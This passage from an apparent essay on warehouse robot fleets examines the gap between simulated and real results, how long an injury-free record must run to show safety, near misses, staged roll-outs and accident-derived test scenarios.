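This result also matters for blame assignment. In most of their simulations, Rustagi and Saisubramanian gave new policies to half the robots and left the other half with their old ones. Cross-play might reveal problems with this mixture, but their robots could not obstruct one another, so the simulations could not reveal them.

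### Simulated and physical fleets

Borse and colleagues ran the same trips in simulation and with real Robotinos, wheeled robots made for teaching and research, on a field of 6 by 12 metres. The real trips took about 1 per cent longer than the simulated ones with one robot, and about 16 per cent longer with three.

Simulated and real travel times matched well for one robot partly because the researchers had adjusted the simulated motors to make them match. They made no such adjustment for encounters between robots. The simulated robots also knew their exact positions, while the real ones had to estimate theirs and had trouble detecting semi-transparent obstacles. The real robots therefore got into difficulty more often and lost time recovering. On one set of routes, collisions added to the delays.

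Timing can also make real results differ from simulated ones. In many simulations all the robots act at the same instant, whereas real robots respond with different delays. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) points out that the same robots can therefore end up in different situations even when they start from the same positions and choose the same actions. If two robots approach a crossing and the one that should go first responds half a second late, the other may already be in the way.

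That paper measures the effect with a second, more realistic simulator and, for simplicity, calls the difference between the two simulators the "sim-to-real gap". A figure with that name may therefore include no measurements from a real site. *Reconstruction and Discrete-Event Simulation Assessment* (2026), a study of warehouse models, notes that agreement between two models does not show that either matches measurements from a real warehouse.

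*JaxRobotarium* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares simulated and real results on a larger scale. The researchers trained teams in simulation and ran them on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely. In one task, robots make deliveries between zones, and another task adapts RWARE to a floor without grid cells. For each method, the researchers took the best of five trained policies and ran it five times in simulation and five times on real robots. The table shows average deliveries. The last column averages all five policies over 100 simulated runs each. The methods QMIX and PQN learn how much reward to expect from each action.

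| Task | Method | 5 simulated runs | 5 real runs | 500 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | QMIX | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Warehouse | PQN | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Warehouse | IPPO | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Adapted RWARE | QMIX | 0.8 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Adapted RWARE | PQN | 1.0 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Adapted RWARE | IPPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

In the adapted RWARE, QMIX delivered almost eight times as many shelves with real robots as in the matching simulation, and went from slightly behind PQN to far ahead. Jain and colleagues explain that a small difference in position can change what the robots do next, and this change can then grow. They conclude that a simulator that is accurate for one robot may be inaccurate for several.

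Chance probably contributed as well. PQN averaged 1.0 deliveries per run over five simulated runs and 5.9 over 500, with no change to the robots. Five runs are too few to measure the gap in this task or say which method is better.

Training with random errors in the robots' movements may bring simulated and real results closer together. In a task where robots chase another robot, it made QMIX's results nearly equal, at 1.7 catches in simulation and 1.8 with real robots. PQN's real result rose from about half of its simulated result to 70 per cent of it.

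There were no collisions in the real or simulated runs of the main comparison, largely because a separate program changes a robot's commands when that robot gets too close to another. The experiment therefore measures a gap in performance and does not show how safe the learned policies would be without that program.

Timing also becomes harder to predict as a fleet grows, even within a single simulator. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) trains a neural network to predict when each robot will reach each point of its route. On a simulated warehouse map, the average error rose from 2.2 per cent with 50 robots to 4.6 per cent with 500. The network learned from the same simulator, so these figures don't measure how well it would predict the timing of real robots.

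*Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a collision-avoidance policy trained in simulation worked on physical robots without further tuning, including in a warehouse scenario. The researchers credit the policy's inputs, which they chose to be robust to differences between simulated and real conditions. This suggests that careful design can make the gap between simulation and reality very small for a task such as avoiding whatever is nearby. That gap is harder to close for a blocked corridor, where the harm depends on when people want to pass.

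A simulation may also leave out what matters most for safety. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) reports tests of industrial mobile robots in a research centre and in a digital twin that copied the layouts, obstacles, starting points and goals. Each policy was run 300 times in the twin in each of four scenarios with fixed obstacles. The twin left out the scenario with moving obstacles, and protective stops were not measured in it. An operator could use the twin to study whether the robots reach their goals, but not how often they would stop for a person.

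These studies measure the gap between simulated and real results in travel time and deliveries, but none measures a gap in harm to people. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's test with two real robots comes closest because it counts harmful states, but they report no simulation of the same floor to compare it with.

### Three million hours without an injury

The most direct evidence that a fleet is safe would be a long record without injuries. Suppose injuries happen independently at a steady rate of λ per robot-hour. The chance of having none in T hours is then

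P(no injuries) = e^(−λT)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the injury rate is below λ, a fleet must run without injury for long enough that a fleet with rate λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. The chance of no injuries in T robot-hours at that rate is e^(−λT), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. For a limit of one injury per million robot-hours, T is about three million robot-hours. A fleet of 100 robots running 20 hours a day accumulates 730,000 robot-hours a year, so it would need about four years. Any injury during that time makes the test longer.

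| Injuries during the test | Robot-hours needed | Years for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 4.1 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 6.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 8.6 |

The limit is not very strict, since a fleet of this size that only just met it would injure someone about every 16 months. A fleet twice as safe as the limit would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million hours without an injury, so most such fleets would need a longer test.

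As with tests of learned perception, only hours spent near people count, and a major software update may mean starting again.

Showing that a new method has made a site safer takes even longer than showing that the site meets a limit. Suppose the injury rate is one per million robot-hours and the method halves it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the operator would need about 54 injuries, 36 before the change and 18 after it. With 100 robots, that would take almost 50 years of records before the change and almost 50 years after it.

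At the speed researchers have reported for RWARE, four simulated robots could complete three million robot-hours in about a week on one processor core. But RWARE has no people to injure, so a record of no injuries would be meaningless. Even in a simulator with people, running more hours reduces only the error due to chance. It would not correct the estimate if, for example, the simulated people always step aside and real people sometimes do not.

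The milder side effects that most of this research addresses are much easier to measure. If robots block a corridor ten times a day and a new method halves that, then by the same calculation the operator needs to count for less than four days before the change and less than four days after it. But blockages cluster on busy days, so the operator should count for a few weeks. A trial on the real floor is still practical, so the final answer doesn't have to come from a simulation.

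### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have injured someone but did not, such as a robot braking hard for a person. They are much more common than injuries, so they provide evidence sooner. If each of 100 robots brakes hard for a person once every 100 operating hours, the fleet does so about 20 times a day, and an operator could detect within two days that the rate had halved.

Near misses help predict injuries only if both have the same causes. A method might halve the number of hard stops in open aisles without reducing the risk to workers crouching under raised forks. The AGV accident might have happened without any warning, since the vehicle was placing a load where its software allowed.

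The number of stops can also fall because a robot's protective field has been shortened, which lets people get closer before the robot reacts. An operator should therefore record the distance and speed at which each stop began, and keep the fields the same throughout a comparison.

### Staged roll-outs

A staged roll-out limits the damage if a method performs worse than expected. The operator can first let the new software calculate routes without sending them to the robots, then try it in an area without people, and finally on a floor that robots and people share. Before each stage, the operator should set a rule for when to go back.

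An early stage proves little about the injury rate. Ten robots running 20 hours a day for a week complete 1,400 robot-hours. If nobody is hurt, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below one injury per 470 robot-hours. An injury-free month with 100 robots lowers that bound to about one per 20,000 robot-hours, which is enough to catch a very serious mistake but is still 50 times the limit of one per million.

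To find joint side effects, it would be better to start a trial in one part of the building, with as many robots as the final system will have there, than to start with a tenth of the fleet spread across the whole building. Ten robots form only 45 pairs that could get in each other's way, compared with 4,950 for 100 robots, so the smaller fleet could run perfectly and the trial could still miss a corridor that becomes blocked when four loaded robots meet.

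The trial also has to last long enough for slow failures like the collapse in Cao's simulation to appear. Switching between the old and new methods every week or two would help separate the effect of the software from that of a busy month, provided workers know which rules the robots are following.

### Scenarios from accident reports

A designer can turn an accident report into a simulated test. To recreate the AGV accident, the designer could place a simulated worker among the pallets, change the map while the worker is there and count how often a load comes down on an occupied spot. The designer could then add a safeguard, such as requiring someone on the floor to confirm each map change, and repeat the test. Varying the worker's position and the timing of the change would show whether the safeguard also works in circumstances that differ from those of the 2019 accident.

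When the cause of an incident is unknown, the test should include several possible causes. For the Erith fire, one version could begin with a route-planning mistake, another with a mechanical fault, and a third with a robot that stops unexpectedly. A safeguard that works in all three is a better choice than one that works only if a guess about the cause is right.

These scenarios make a simulation more relevant, but they cover only accidents that have already happened and that someone described in enough detail. They also do not show how often an accident would occur, because the designer creates the dangerous situation on purpose. If developers tune a method on the same scenarios they later use to judge it, the method may pass without being any safer in other situations. Keeping some scenarios back for the final test reduces this problem.

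### Domains that were never meant to certify anything

Researchers can fairly reply that nobody built these simple domains to certify a warehouse as safe. RWARE was introduced as a test of coordination when rewards are rare. Choudhury and colleagues say that they exclude catastrophic harm, and Jain and colleagues say that their platform does not fully close the gap between simulation and reality. Many groups can repeat an experiment in a small, fast domain and find out why a method works, which would be harder in a detailed model of one building.

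The reply answers the charge that the research is worthless, but the wording of some of the papers also encourages a broader reading. Rustagi and Saisubramanian introduce their problem with "To ensure safe and efficient operation", and Qu and colleagues give robots working with people in warehouses as an example of where collaboration matters. A buyer could easily mistake a lower penalty for a lower risk of injury.

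Researchers could make their results more useful to operators without simulating a warehouse in detail. They could report simulated people's waiting times alongside the penalty, since an operator can measure waiting times on a real floor. They could also break one assumption at a time, for example by letting robots block one another, making a fifth of the feedback wrong, or scoring the robots with a different penalty from the one used for planning. If a method still outperforms the alternatives under each of these changes, an operator has a better reason to try it in one part of a building.
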